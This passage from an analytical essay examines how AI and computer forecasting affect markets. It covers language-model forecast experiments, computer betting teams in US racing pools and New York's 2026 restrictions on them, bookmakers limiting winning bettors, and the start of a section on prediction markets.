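Shimao also looked for the same pattern outside the simulations. The larger test used 58,807 quarterly observations of American companies from 2018 to 2025. A simple statistical model with 14 inputs and a more flexible one with 54 predicted how far the next earnings report would differ from analysts' expectations. Adding the current share price, the company's market value and the latest month's return reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the flexible model's by 0.14%.

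So market prices helped the weaker forecaster more, as the theory predicts. Both gains are small, though, and the data don't show who was using AI. The test is evidence that a price can partly replace analysis, but it doesn't show whether AI trading has changed the information in prices.

On the day of the earnings reports, share prices moved much less in response to the part of the surprise that the richer model had predicted than to the part it had missed. Investors may already have traded on the predictable part, or they may have considered it less important for the company's value.

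The second test measured how much a language model changes its forecast when it receives private information. GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol saw anonymized accounts for 50 company-quarters, followed by an invented research note that predicted either a good or a bad earnings surprise. When the models also saw past share returns, GPT-6.1 Sol moved its forecast about 6% less than GPT-5.2 did in response to the note. This gap was nearly twice as large as the gap without the returns.

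That fits the idea that a better analyst needs the clue less, but other results from the same experiment leave this uncertain. Both models responded more to the note when they had the share returns, but the simple version of the theory predicts that extra public data would make them respond less. In an earlier trial, most of the gap remained when Shimao swapped in another company's returns. In a separate check, past returns did not help predict earnings. The newer model may simply treat outside advice differently.

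### Gathering facts and processing them

Shimao's investors get their clues for free. Real investors pay for theirs, by visiting suppliers, counting cars in car parks or interviewing former employees, and they can stop if the research no longer pays. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), Brian Weller examined whether algorithmic trading discourages this research. He measured how much of a share's response to earnings news happened in the weeks before the report came out. A large early move means that some investors had worked out the news for themselves. Prices before the report contained 9–13% less of the coming news for each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading.

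Weller studied mostly fast-trading programs from before language models. These programs could discourage research by detecting a well-informed buyer's orders and raising the price before the buyer had finished buying. If AI forecasting also lowers the value of private clues, as in Shimao's model, researchers would have another reason to gather fewer of them, and the loss of precision would exceed 16%.

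Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (2025). In their model, fund managers search data for a predictor of an asset's payoff and stop when they find one that is good enough. With more data, the best predictors improve, but managers may also stop searching sooner. Prices still become more informative, as Galanis also notes, and managers' average performance can fall because less mispricing is left. In their 2018 model, cheap raw data could reduce demand for careful, slower research and make prices less informative in the long run. The later result therefore depends on how investors turn data into trades.

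Evidence from the ChatGPT period covers news that companies have already published. Sheng and colleagues found that shares held by hedge funds that relied heavily on AI reacted more strongly in the first two days after an earnings report and drifted less in the following weeks, meaning the market absorbed the news faster. Spreads on the shares these funds traded widened in 2022, especially on the days of earnings reports, presumably because market makers feared trading against better-informed funds. By 2024, when most hedge funds had similar tools, this widening had disappeared.

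These findings are compatible with Weller's, because prices can absorb a report faster once it is published and still reflect less of its news beforehand. A useful next test would apply Weller's measure to the years since 2022 and compare companies that AI-reliant funds trade heavily with those they mostly ignore. If Shimao is right, prices of the heavily traded companies should move less before an earnings report when the news could not have come from public records.

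## Horse racing: computer teams in a shared betting pool

A fund that finds an underpriced share knows roughly what it will pay before it buys, but bettors at American racetracks don't know the payout until betting closes, because the winners split a shared pool of bets. A bettor who can forecast well and bet last therefore has a large advantage. Computer teams can do both, and tracks refund part of the fee to them because they bet so much.

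### How a pool pays

The track adds up all the bets of one type on a race, keeps the takeout, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner, in proportion to their stakes:

**return per dollar on a winning bet = (1 − takeout) × total pool ÷ amount bet on the winner**

Suppose the pool is $100,000, the takeout is 20%, and $20,000 is bet on one horse. If that horse wins, its backers share $80,000 and get $4 for every dollar staked. If its true chance of winning is 25%, its backers break even on average, which is a very good result in a pool that returns an average of 80 cents per dollar.

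The odds displayed before a race show only what the pool would pay if betting stopped then. Someone who bets at $4 may end up with $3.79, or with $5. The track collects the same takeout whichever horse wins. A bookmaker, by contrast, promises a fixed payout and can refuse a customer who wins too often.

Tracks run separate pools for harder bets, such as the exacta, where the bettor names the first two horses in order, and the pick six, where the bettor names the winners of six races.

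### Benter's model

Bill Benter, an American card counter, flew to Hong Kong in September 1985 with three computers and a statistical model of horse races. According to Betkyo's *Bill Benter's Hong Kong horse racing model explained*, an article on an online casino's blog, the model had to overcome a takeout of 17–19%. Benter published the method in 1994. The first step was to estimate each horse's chance from its record and the conditions of the race. The second step was to blend that estimate with the chance implied by the public's bets:

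**combined chance is proportional to (model's chance)^a × (crowd's chance)^b**

The weights *a* and *b* come from past races, and the results are scaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model gives three horses chances of 30%, 45% and 25%, while the crowd's bets imply 20%, 50% and 30%. With both weights at 0.5, the first horse's product is √(0.30 × 0.20) = 0.245, and the other two are 0.474 and 0.274. The first horse's combined chance is therefore 0.245 ÷ 0.993, or about 25%. If the pool pays $4 per dollar bet on that horse, the expected return on a $1 bet is $1.20 using the model's estimate alone and about 99 cents using the combined chance.

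Someone relying on the model alone would bet heavily on a horse that is not worth backing. The crowd knows things that the model leaves out, and the horses that look most underpriced are often the ones the model has got wrong. Blending the model's estimates with the crowd's odds also gives a bettor a reason to wait, since the crowd's opinion is most complete just before the race.

### A late bet with a rebate

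Now let a computer team bet last on the horse with the true 25% chance. The team also gets a rebate of 10% of its stake, win or lose. Each dollar it adds lowers the payout for everyone who backed that horse, including the team itself:

| Team's late bet | Payout per dollar if the horse wins | Average return per dollar from the pool | Team's average profit with the rebate | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
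| $0 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| $700 | $3.89 | $0.97 | $51 | −$19 |
| $1,400 | $3.79 | $0.95 | $67 | −$73 |
| $2,860 | $3.60 | $0.90 | $0 | −$286 |

The best bet size is about $1,400. At that size, the pool returns a little under 95 cents per dollar on average and the rebate adds 10 cents, so the team makes an average of about $67. Without the rebate, any bet on this horse would lose money on average.

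The casual bettors who backed the horse would otherwise have broken even, but because of the team's bet they lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, or $1,047 in total. The people who backed the other horses gain about $840, because the team's money is in the pool when its horse loses. Casual bettors as a group are therefore $207 worse off. The team gets $67 of that, and the remaining $140 goes to the track and the other businesses that share the takeout.

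If more teams find the same horse, they will together bet up to about $2,860. At that point the horse returns 90 cents per dollar, and even with the 10% rebate nobody profits from betting more. Well-informed bettors without a rebate would stop when the return fell to a dollar.

Real teams' results are close to that limit. Bill Nader, head of California's racehorse owners' group, said in 2024 that the teams got back 90–92% of what they bet before rebates, according to *CHRB June Meeting* (2024), a report on the state's racing regulator in the trade newspaper TDN. TrueNicks' *Balance Between CAW, Retail Market Sought in California* ("CAW" means computer-assisted wagering), on the same hearing, says the bets alone often do not make a profit, while the large rebates can. But TDN's *Update on CAW in California* cites betting records in which some players averaged returns of more than 105% in some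 pools before any rebate.

### Who the teams are

The industry defines computer-assisted wagering mainly by speed. Scott Daruty, who runs the betting platform Elite Turf Club, said in a 2025 BloodHorse interview, *Elite Turf Club President on Computer-Assisted Wagering*, that its distinguishing feature is placing more than six bets per second. Elite handles most of this betting in California, and most of its customers live outside the United States.

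There are very few computer teams. Elite Turf Club told California's regulator in a 2024 letter, *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering*, that it had between 12 and 20 members and a minimum stake of $20 million a year. It does not advertise for members and had added fewer than five in four years. One customer, known as Elite 17, bet $63.4 million on races at Del Mar, near San Diego, in 2024. That was 46% of all the money Elite's customers bet there, according to figures from Thoroughbred Daily News.

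Elite 17 paid a lower fee than the others. A second large customer had a similar deal in 2021 but had declined it by 2023, reportedly because it required a seven-figure advance payment. That customer's betting at Del Mar fell by more than $32 million over those two years. A difference of a few percentage points in fees can therefore determine which computer teams keep betting in the pool.

The rebate comes out of the takeout. A track charges the platform a *host fee* on each bet, and the platform can return the rest of the takeout, minus small costs, to the customer. Santa Anita, near Los Angeles, charged 11.75% on win bets, where the takeout was 15.43%, so the rebate was negligible. In most other pools it charged 8.75%, which leaves about 11% to return where the takeout is 20%. In the year to June 2025, according to BloodHorse, the teams supplied 11.2% of Santa Anita's win pool but 22.9%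 of its betting overall.

Racetrack companies own the platforms. The Stronach Group, which owns Santa Anita, holds 80% of Elite, and the New York Racing Association (NYRA), the non-profit body that runs New York's main thoroughbred tracks, holds 20%. Churchill Downs, which stages the Kentucky Derby, owns a rival called Velocity. Daruty argues that owning Elite lets tracks see what their largest customers are doing and adjust the fees. This ownership also means that the companies responsible for protecting casual bettors earn money from those bettors' strongest opponents.

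### What everyone else loses

Elite's letter to the regulator includes a sum for the cost to ordinary bettors. In general terms, it is

**others' return = (1 − takeout − teams' share × teams' return) ÷ (1 − teams' share)**

If the takeout is 20%, and computer teams bet 20% of the money and get back 90% of what they bet, everyone else gets back 77.5 cents per dollar instead of 80. With Nader's estimate of a 25% share and a 91% return, everyone else gets back about 76.3 cents.

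The measured loss is somewhat smaller than the calculated loss of 2.5%. Daruty told BloodHorse that returns for customers of Xpressbet, a betting site that Stronach also owns, had fallen by 1.6% over ten years. Daruty considered the two figures consistent because some teams were already betting at the start of the period. The comparison is rough because Xpressbet's customers include skilled bettors as well as casual ones, and people may also have moved to bets with a higher takeout.

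Averages like this can hide much larger losses among the least skilled. The interviewer had calculated that people betting at the track lost over 28% of their stakes at a September meeting at Churchill Downs and over 32% at Kentucky Downs. Daruty replied that many people at the track come once or twice a year. That is probably true and would help explain the heavy losses, but the figures don't separate what the teams took from what these bettors would have lost anyway.

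Casual bettors would probably do somewhat better if the teams left. Daruty compares them to a weak poker player whose strongest opponent gets up from the table, and says the next-best player will take the money instead. This is only partly convincing, because few of the remaining skilled bettors would have such large rebates, so they would stop betting on a horse much sooner. In Elite's own calculation, the other bettors' return rises from 77.5 to 80 cents on the dollar if nobody replaces the teams. With fewer and weaker replacements, it would be somewhere in between.

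### Odds that change after the race has started

Most bettors notice changes in the odds but not a loss of two or three cents per dollar. According to Elite, the tote, the computer system that runs the pools, needs 13 to 17 seconds to collect the last bets and publish new odds, so a horse's odds can drop sharply while it is already running. It looks as if someone placed a bet while watching the race. Elite says that closing the pools stops all betting, and that officials very rarely forget to close them.

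In a sample of Santa Anita races, teams supplied about 17% of the win pool but 43% of the money that arrived in the last minute. Over a full year, their share of last-minute money was 30%. Ordinary bettors also bet late, because they no longer have to queue at a window. In the autumn of 2025 Santa Anita restricted the teams' win bets in the last two minutes, and their betting in that pool almost disappeared. Even so, the winner's price fell by at least 10% in the last 30 seconds in 15% of races, so other people cause late changes too. Daruty did not say how often this had happened before the restriction, so it is unclear how much the rule helped.

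Under the rule, the teams bet nearly $8.5 million less across all pools at that meeting than a year earlier, which Daruty says cost the track about $750,000 in fees over 16 days.

Hong Kong's teams bet in the final minutes rather than the final seconds, and the displays there highlight horses whose odds are moving. The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation (2023), an American group that campaigns for bettors, points out that the public can then copy the teams' opinions for free. Earlier betting makes the pool work more like a stock market, where uninformed investors can learn from prices some of what informed ones know. If the teams bet last, casual bettors have to commit their money without that information.

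### New York's restrictions

Since July 2021, NYRA had barred the teams from its win pools for the last two minutes before a race. In February 2026 it announced that high-speed betting would also stop one minute before the scheduled start in every pool that had no such limit (McKenna, 2026, *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity*). It also removed the teams from its pick-five and pick-six pools altogether (Horse Racing Nation, 2026, *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules*; "handle" is the total amount bet). NYRA introduced the new restrictions on 5 February, paused them the next day for work on the tote (Hegarty, 2026, *NYRA temporarily suspends CAW restrictions*), and resumed them on 11 February.

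From then until late May, the teams' share of NYRA's betting was 12–13%, down from 20–22%. Most of the drop came from two of about 20 teams. The Daily Racing Form (DRF) article *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) says those two left entirely. But in TDN's *With Guardrails In Place, CAW Play At NYRA Has Fallen* (2026), NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, says that none left but some were "dramatically down". O'Rourke also said that teams had cut back most in the pools where others can see money come in, because they don't want to reveal their bets.

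The first results looked bad. DRF's *Final winter meet sees sharp drop in all-sources handle* (2026) reports that betting on the winter season at Aqueduct, in New York City, fell 23.9%, from $255.6 million to $194.6 million. Only about 5 percentage points of that drop came from the teams, and the rule covered only the last two of the three months. Snow and cold cancelled nine days of racing, seven of them at weekends, and the replacement days were weekdays. There were 353 races instead of 388, with slightly fewer horses in each. Fewer races explain about 9 points of the drop, but betting per race also fell by 16%. Betting across the country fell by 7.1% in the first quarter, according to DRF's *United States handle, field size took a hit in March* (2026).

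Later results were better, especially on the big occasions. The changes below are from the same period a year earlier:

| NYRA racing in 2026 | Computer teams | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All racing, 11 February to 28 May | −48.4% | −2.6% | about −12% |
| Belmont Stakes festival, 3–7 June | −44.7% | +12.7% | +1.1% |
| Saratoga, opening weekend in July | −40% | +13.8% | +1.7% |
| Saratoga, first half of the summer | −29% | +6.8% | −0.4% |

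The 12% is calculated from the other two figures in the row and the teams' earlier share. Horse Racing Nation reports a total fall of 3.4%, but that doesn't fit its own numbers.

The Belmont festival is the most often cited success. Angst (2026), in *Dollars & Sense*, noted that ordinary bettors staked $20 million more than a year earlier, more than replacing the $17.9 million that the teams withdrew. However, rain had spoiled the main day in 2025, leaving an average of 6.1 horses per race in 12 races. In 2026 there were 14 races averaging 8.8 horses, and more horses usually attract more bets. The main race had nine runners instead of eight, yet bets on that race alone fell 20.9%. DRF considered the restrictions the most likely cause.

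The summer season at Saratoga, in upstate New York, was a longer test. It ended in September with $905.4 million in bets, according to McKenna's *NYRA concludes summer meet at Saratoga Race Course* (2026). This was a record for the summer season and 3.5% more than in the comparable period of 2025, according to Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026). Betting by the teams fell about 29%.

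In the same article, the professional bettor Jonathan Stettin asked how NYRA classifies bets that teams place after the cutoff. Teams may still place up to six bets per second then, and NYRA says quite a number do. If NYRA counts those slower bets as ordinary customers' betting, some of the growth in that category is only relabelling. At the halfway point, the teams' betting had fallen by $27.9 million and everyone else's had risen by $26.1 million. Relabelling would produce such similar amounts, but so would casual bettors returning to a game they trusted more. Stettin did not accuse NYRA of reclassifying bets, but he asked it to publish its method.

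The teams may also have withdrawn because of taxes. In July, NYRA's finance chief blamed a $32 million fall in betting on the teams' response to the restrictions and to changes in tax law, according to TrueNicks' *NYRA Details Belmont Park Reconstruction, Business* (2026). The tax change is presumably the 2025 federal law that lets gamblers deduct only 90% of their losses starting in 2026. Under that rule, an American who wins $10 million and loses $10 million owes tax on $1 million despite making no profit. The rule would hurt American teams at every track, whether or not the track has a cutoff.

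A good estimate of the restrictions' effect would compare NYRA's betting per race with that of similar tracks that didn't change their rules, adjusting for the number of runners and the day of the week. The published totals don't allow this comparison. They show that total betting can hold up on popular days even when the teams bet less, but the evidence for ordinary weeks is much weaker.

### Steadier odds and accurate odds

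NYRA got the steadier odds it wanted. Its volatility index, which measures how far expected exacta payouts move late in the betting, fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59 after the rule began, according to DRF. The remaining teams now place most of their bets just before the cutoff.

Steady odds are not necessarily accurate, though. If the late money is well informed, it moves the final odds closer to the horses' true chances. In 1982, Peter Asch, Burton Malkiel and Richard Quandt found signs of this in 729 races at Atlantic City, where late money tended to favour the eventual winners. The cutoff could therefore improve the odds that bettors see beforehand but make the final odds less accurate.

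Researchers could settle the matter by applying the calibration test for football odds to races from before and after February 2026. They would test both the final odds and the odds one minute before the start, which casual bettors use. If the one-minute odds have become more accurate and the accuracy of the final odds has hardly changed, the rule has helped casual bettors.

### Texas lets the teams in

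Sam Houston Race Park in Texas did the opposite of New York and began taking bets from some of Elite's international customers in early 2025. Average daily betting rose 74%, from $122,490 in the first three weeks of the season to $212,807 in the next six, according to Horse Racing Nation's *Sam Houston* (2025). Betting went from 14.5% below the previous year's level to 34.2% above it.

But these pools are tiny. Because of a dispute over federal safety rules, Texas tracks cannot take bets on their thoroughbred races from American outlets outside the state, so the pools could attract little other money. New York already had large pools with many casual bettors, who could react badly to the teams.

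Lone Star Park, near Dallas, had admitted the teams a year earlier, and average daily betting there rose by about $51,600, or 14%. Money from outside the track rose by about $81,000 a day, so betting at the track fell by about $29,000, or roughly 10%. People at the track may have bet less for other reasons, such as the weather or competition from casinos, but total betting can rise even as the game becomes less popular with them.

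### The long decline

Americans bet $11.03 billion on thoroughbred races in 2025, down 2.1% and the fourth annual fall in a row, according to DRF's *Though slight, betting handled declined once again in 2025* (2026). Angst puts the fall since 2000 at 23%. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 87% since then, so the fall in real terms is nearly 60%. In a later column, Angst reported that betting fell another 4.5% in the first half of 2026.

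The teams' bets have hidden part of the decline in betting by everyone else. TDN's *State of the Industry*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that the teams place 20–30% of all bets on American racing. If so, everyone else now bets between $7.7 billion and $8.8 billion a year, compared with a total of about $14.3 billion in 2000, when the teams were presumably much smaller.

Computer teams may be driving other bettors away, but the evidence is not conclusive. The Illinois Racing Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) mentions bettors who say they bet less or stopped because of the teams. California's regulator used to publish betting by account, which allowed the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation to compare betting at Del Mar in 2018 and 2022. After adjusting for inflation and the number of races, it found that the largest computer accounts increased their betting by at least 23% in nine of 11 pools. Everyone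 else's betting fell in nine of the 11.

The regulator then stopped listing the accounts separately, saying that it was unfair to identify some bettors and not others. This makes the comparison hard to repeat. In April 2026 its director, Scott Chaney, said that computer-assisted wagering was "not a problem to be solved" (Past the Wire, *Not a Problem to Be Solved*, 2026). Seven bettors have sued track owners and tote companies under racketeering law. In September the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case (Tupikova, *Churchill Downs, NYRA and Stronach Move to Dismiss the Horseplayers' "Rigged Pools" RICO Suit*, 2026).

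The Del Mar figures fit the bettors' complaint, but they would look much the same if casual bettors had left for another reason. Legal sports betting spread across the United States after a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, and Americans bet $167 billion that way in 2025, according to TDN. It can't explain the earlier decline, because American race betting was already down to about $11 billion in 2019, when most states had barely started to offer sports betting. Casinos and online gambling had grown for years before that, and the teams had been betting in American pools since at least the mid-2000s, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

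Whatever drove the casual bettors away, the teams cannot easily replace their money. According to TDN's analysis, teams bet less as the pools shrink because their own money moves the odds more. In the example of the late bet, halving both the pool and the money on the horse halves the team's most profitable bet size to about $700 and its profit to about $33.

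## Bookmakers: when the house has the model and can refuse the bet

A racetrack can welcome computer teams because other bettors pay their winnings. A bookmaker pays winners out of its own money, at odds it has already promised, so it loses money on anyone who regularly gets better odds than the true chances justify. But unlike a poker site or a stock exchange, it can stop taking that person's bets.

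### The margin in a two-way bet

Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.50 on the favourite in a tennis match and 2.60 on the other player. The break-even chances are 66.7% and 38.5%, which add up to 105.1%. Scaling them down to total 100% gives implied probabilities of 63.4% and 36.6%. If these probabilities are right, someone who bets $100 on either player gets back an average of $95.12, and the bookmaker keeps $4.88.

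A skilled bettor profits only when the bookmaker's error is larger than its margin. A bet on the underdog breaks even at a 38.5% chance of winning, so a bettor who correctly puts the chance at 37.5% knows more than the bookmaker but would still lose money. If the true chance is 40%, a $100 bet returns $104 on average. The margin therefore protects the bookmaker against errors of up to about two percentage points on this player, and as its model improves, fewer errors are large enough to bet on.

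Bookmakers usually keep more than $4.88 per $100. *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur, 2024) reports that online bookmakers in seven American states kept an average of 7.7% of stakes. Parlays probably explain part of the difference, because the customer pays the margin on every leg. At the tennis odds above, a parlay of two bets returns an average of $90.48 per $100 staked, and a parlay of four returns $81.87.

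### How odds move before a match

Bookmakers start with statistical models. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) lists data that go into a football model, including recent results, goals scored, injuries and the weather. Bookmakers then adjust the odds as bets arrive. If too many customers back the home team, a bookmaker may raise the odds on the away team to attract more bets on it.

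Bookmakers call customers who regularly find mispriced odds "sharp", and a large bet from one of them is evidence that the odds are wrong. Some bookmakers, most famously Pinnacle, accept sharp customers partly for this information, and others watch those bookmakers' odds.

The last odds before an event, the *closing odds*, reflect the most information, including team line-ups and late bets. Kaunitz and colleagues tested them on 479,440 football matches from 2005 to 2015, using up to 32 bookmakers. They averaged the odds on each result, divided 1 by the average to get an implied probability, and compared it with how often the result happened. For home wins, the fitted line had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of −3.4 percentage points, mostly because of the bookmakers' margin. When the average odds on the home team were 2.00, which imply a 50% chance, the team won about 47% of the time.

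This accuracy makes closing odds a useful test of a bettor. Someone who bets at 2.20 on a team that closes at 2.00 got odds 10% better than the closing odds, a difference known as *closing line value*. A bettor who beats the closing odds by more than the bookmaker's margin, on average, will probably make money in the long run.

A bookmaker that tracks closing line value can identify a sharp customer within a few dozen bets, possibly while that customer is still losing. This measure compares the odds the customer took with the final odds before the match, so it does not depend on who wins. Skill takes much longer to detect from winnings because luck affects them so much. At odds of about 2.00, each bet either doubles the stake or loses it, so after 250 bets luck alone typically moves a bettor's return by about six percentage points, as much as a good bettor's edge.

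### A program that compared odds

Kaunitz and colleagues did not try to forecast matches better than the bookmakers. Their program took the average odds as a good estimate of each team's chances and looked for a bookmaker that was out of line with the rest. The rule was

**bet if the best odds on offer > 1 ÷ (1 ÷ average odds − 0.05)**

If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the program recommends a bet only when some bookmaker offers more than 2.22. Based on the closing-odds test, the home team wins about 47% of such matches, so a $100 bet at 2.25 returns about $105 on average. A bookmaker might offer 2.25 to attract customers or balance its book, or because it was slow to update its odds.

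| Test | Period | Bets | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, closing odds | 2005 to June 2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation, odds 1–5 hours before the match | September 2015 to February 2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Live odds, no money staked | March to April 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real bets of up to $50 | April to September 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

The ten-year simulation is good evidence that the mispriced odds existed. Betting on random matches at the best available odds would have lost 3.3%. The tests without staked money and with real money are much weaker evidence, because random betting would have done at least as well as their combined result about one time in 11. The real bets made $957.50, which would be a 7.2% return if all 265 bets had been $50. The reported return is higher, probably because some of the stakes were smaller.

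The simulations also make the strategy look better than it is. When the researchers checked live odds, bookmakers had already changed about 30% of the odds on their screen. The strategy still made a profit in a simulation with 30% of matches removed at random, but bookmakers presumably correct their worst errors first, so the missing bets may have been the best ones. A person manually placed the bets the program found.

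Within months, bookmakers were refusing bets, holding them for inspection or cutting the stakes. Sportingbet would accept no more than $1.25 on one bet, and Betway no more than $10.45 on another. The researchers gave up. They concluded that the football betting market is inefficient. The simulations support this as far as the odds go, but a bettor can make little from a mispriced bet if the stake is capped at $1.25.

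### What online gamblers lose

Taylor and colleagues followed the bank card records of 717,724 Americans who used online gambling companies between 2019 and September 2023. The average gambler deposited $1,375 and withdrew $742, and fewer than 5% withdrew more than they deposited. Kenneth Wilbur, one of the researchers, told Clark (2024) that platforms "often ban or throttle frequent winners' accounts".

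The 96% figure is an imprecise measure of losses from sports betting, because the records also cover online casino games and fantasy sports, and money still in a gambling account counts as lost. Many of the losers had also barely begun gambling. Half the panel made two deposits or fewer, and the median loss was $99.

The highest-spending 3% of customers supplied about half of the companies' net revenue. The few winners took out over $100 million more than they put in. The panel as a whole had a net loss of $454.3 million, so the losers must have lost at least $554 million, and at least 18 cents of every dollar they lost went to winning customers. Ten of the 43 people who deposited over $500,000 came out ahead, a far higher proportion than in the whole panel. Some may have been professionals, but a few lucky heavy gamblers would look the same in these records.

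After states legalised online gambling, the share of gamblers spending at least a tenth of their income on it rose about five times as much among the poorest third as among the richest third.

### Whom bookmakers turn away

A bookmaker can close an account, but more often it lowers the customer's *stake factor*, the percentage of the standard maximum bet that the customer may place. If the standard maximum is $1,000 and the stake factor is 10%, the customer can bet at most $100.

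In early 2025 Britain's Gambling Commission asked large betting firms for data on almost 15 million accounts. The firms had restricted 643,779 of them, or 4.31%, according to the law firm Wiggin. About 47% of the restricted accounts had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts. (The American figure of 4% is lower partly because it adds up each person's results across all companies and includes casino games.)

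These figures imply that firms had restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of the others. Bookmakers presumably left most winners unrestricted because they could tell that those customers had been lucky. More than half of the restricted customers had made no profit. This fits a system that judges customers more by how they bet, for instance by their closing line value, than by what they have won.

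The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have reduced limits, and those who didn't were more likely to have raised ones. On average, operators had limited 0.64% of accounts by December 2024. They had cut about 70% of those to less than a quarter of the standard maximum, and one in eight to less than 1% of it. Most customers' stake factors did not change over the next six months, even when their closing line value had changed substantially. The commission also asked operators whether they use AI to set limits, but promised to keep the answers confidential.

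The British share is larger partly because it includes closed accounts. Neither figure is a good guide to keen bettors, who are more likely to run into limits. In a survey of almost 10,000 bettors for Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, 31.9% reported a restriction in the past 12 months, up from 25.6% in 2023. Respondents probably bet much more than the average account holder, and bettors with a grievance may be more likely to reply.

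Betting limits reduce the value of a better forecasting program. Suppose a program finds 500 bets a year at a bookmaker, with an average edge of 5% after the margin. At $1,000 a bet, it makes $25,000. If the bookmaker cuts the stake factor to 1%, each bet falls to $10 and the program makes $250. Doubling its edge would then add only another $250. A better program also beats the closing odds by more, so the bookmaker is likely to spot it sooner. A bookmaker can cut off a computer team's income with one decision, whereas a team betting into a racing pool is limited by the effect of its own money on the odds.

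Casual bettors, unlike casual poker players, don't play against sharp customers, and at a given set of odds they lose the same margin whether or not the bookmaker has good software. But better software can help the bookmaker find the customers who lose most. In Massachusetts, customers with raised betting limits were far more likely to be VIPs, who get a personal host and incentives to bet. DraftKings gave VIP status to a ProPublica reporter who deliberately bet like a problem gambler, according to Pearson (2026), in *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*.

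### The argument over limits

Bookmakers say they are entitled to control their own risks. According to SBC News (2025), the British regulator agrees that operators may act in their commercial interests, and the government's review of gambling law proposed no change. Operators in Massachusetts have also stressed that they limit few customers.

Limits on winners may also keep the odds better for everyone else. In *Business Process Audits*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes Stone, who wants regulators to remove these limits and limit losers instead. Stone expects this to force betting sites to charge higher margins, which would put many gamblers off. Kling doubts that the proposal would help, and says that at best it would act as a tax on the firms' excess profits, with the money going to winning gamblers. Suppose ordinary customers lose $8 per $100 staked, sharp customers gain $5, and the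 sharp ones place a tenth of the money. The bookmaker keeps $6.70 per $100 overall. To get back to the $8 it would keep without sharp customers, it would have to worsen the odds enough to take another $1.30 per $100 from everyone, so ordinary customers would lose $9.30.

The size of that effect is uncertain, because nobody knows how much sharp customers would bet if bookmakers let them. Worse odds would drive some of them away, and a bookmaker that took their bets could use those bets to correct its odds. Pinnacle has long worked roughly this way with low margins, but companies that spend heavily on advertising and free bets may not be able to do the same.

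Kaunitz and colleagues compare limits to "bait and switch", in which a shop advertises goods it does not intend to sell, because bookmakers publish odds to everyone and then refuse the people most likely to profit from them. They want governments to make bookmakers admit that they ban successful customers, or to forbid the bans. Admitting to the bans would do bookmakers little harm and give them no reason to worsen the odds for other customers.

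Since 1 June 2026, Massachusetts has required operators to notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them, giving a specific reason and the markets affected, as Edelstein (2026) reports in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why*. The rule is the first of its kind in the United States and also covers people whom operators limited years ago. It does not restrict whom an operator may limit or by how much.

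The first letters telling Massachusetts bettors why they had been limited were vague. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* says DraftKings told one customer that it had seen activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". Fanatics mentioned possible arbitrage, which means betting on every outcome at different bookmakers whose odds are far enough apart to guarantee a profit. DraftKings told another customer that they seemed to be exploiting delays in live odds, much as fast traders exploit outdated offers on a stock exchange. In *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, Edelstein noticed the same typo in two DraftKings letters, which suggests they came from a template.

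*Take It To The Limit*, in the newsletter Straight to the Point, reports that operators had told the commission they limited the vast majority of these customers for violations. The published letters mostly describe people looking for good odds. But customers chose which letters to post, and those caught breaking the rules have less reason to post theirs. The commission plans to audit the operators' records, which would give a fairer sample.

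The commission's staff also suggested studying a cap on the share of customers an operator may limit, and a rule tying the highest limits to the lowest. Under that rule, an operator that cut one customer to 1% of the standard bet could raise nobody above 199%. A consultant told the commission that the best solution was to increase competition by letting in exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that accept sharp customers (Dorson, 2025, *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*).

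## Prediction markets: who profits where bots are welcome

Prediction markets have little reason to turn winners away, because the winnings come from other customers, not the company that runs the venue. The two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, let people and programs trade *event contracts*, which are $1 contracts on future events.

### How an event contract works

Suppose one customer offers 60 cents for "yes" on a football team winning and another offers 40 cents for "no". Polymarket matches the two offers because they add up to $1, as Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) explain in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*. It takes the money and creates one "yes" contract and one "no" contract. After the game, one contract pays $1 and the other pays nothing. Either customer can sell before then. If the team scores early and "yes" rises to 75 cents, the first customer can sell for a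 15-cent gain.

The exchange has the whole dollar before the match begins, so it owes the same amount whichever side wins. It earns fees on trading, and winning customers tend to keep trading. Both exchanges accept orders from software, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that Polymarket pays rewards to people who leave offers open for others to accept.

The contracts cover elections, the weather and the price of bitcoin, but sport brings in much of the trade. It made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume and 39% of Polymarket's from January 2024 to November 2025, according to DeFi Rate's *New Report*. Politics accounts for 32% of Polymarket's volume but only 4% of Kalshi's, according to Pew Research Center. The two exchanges' combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Volume then doubled between May and July, mostly because of sport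 (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*). The November midterm elections drew only $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*).

### A few thousand winners

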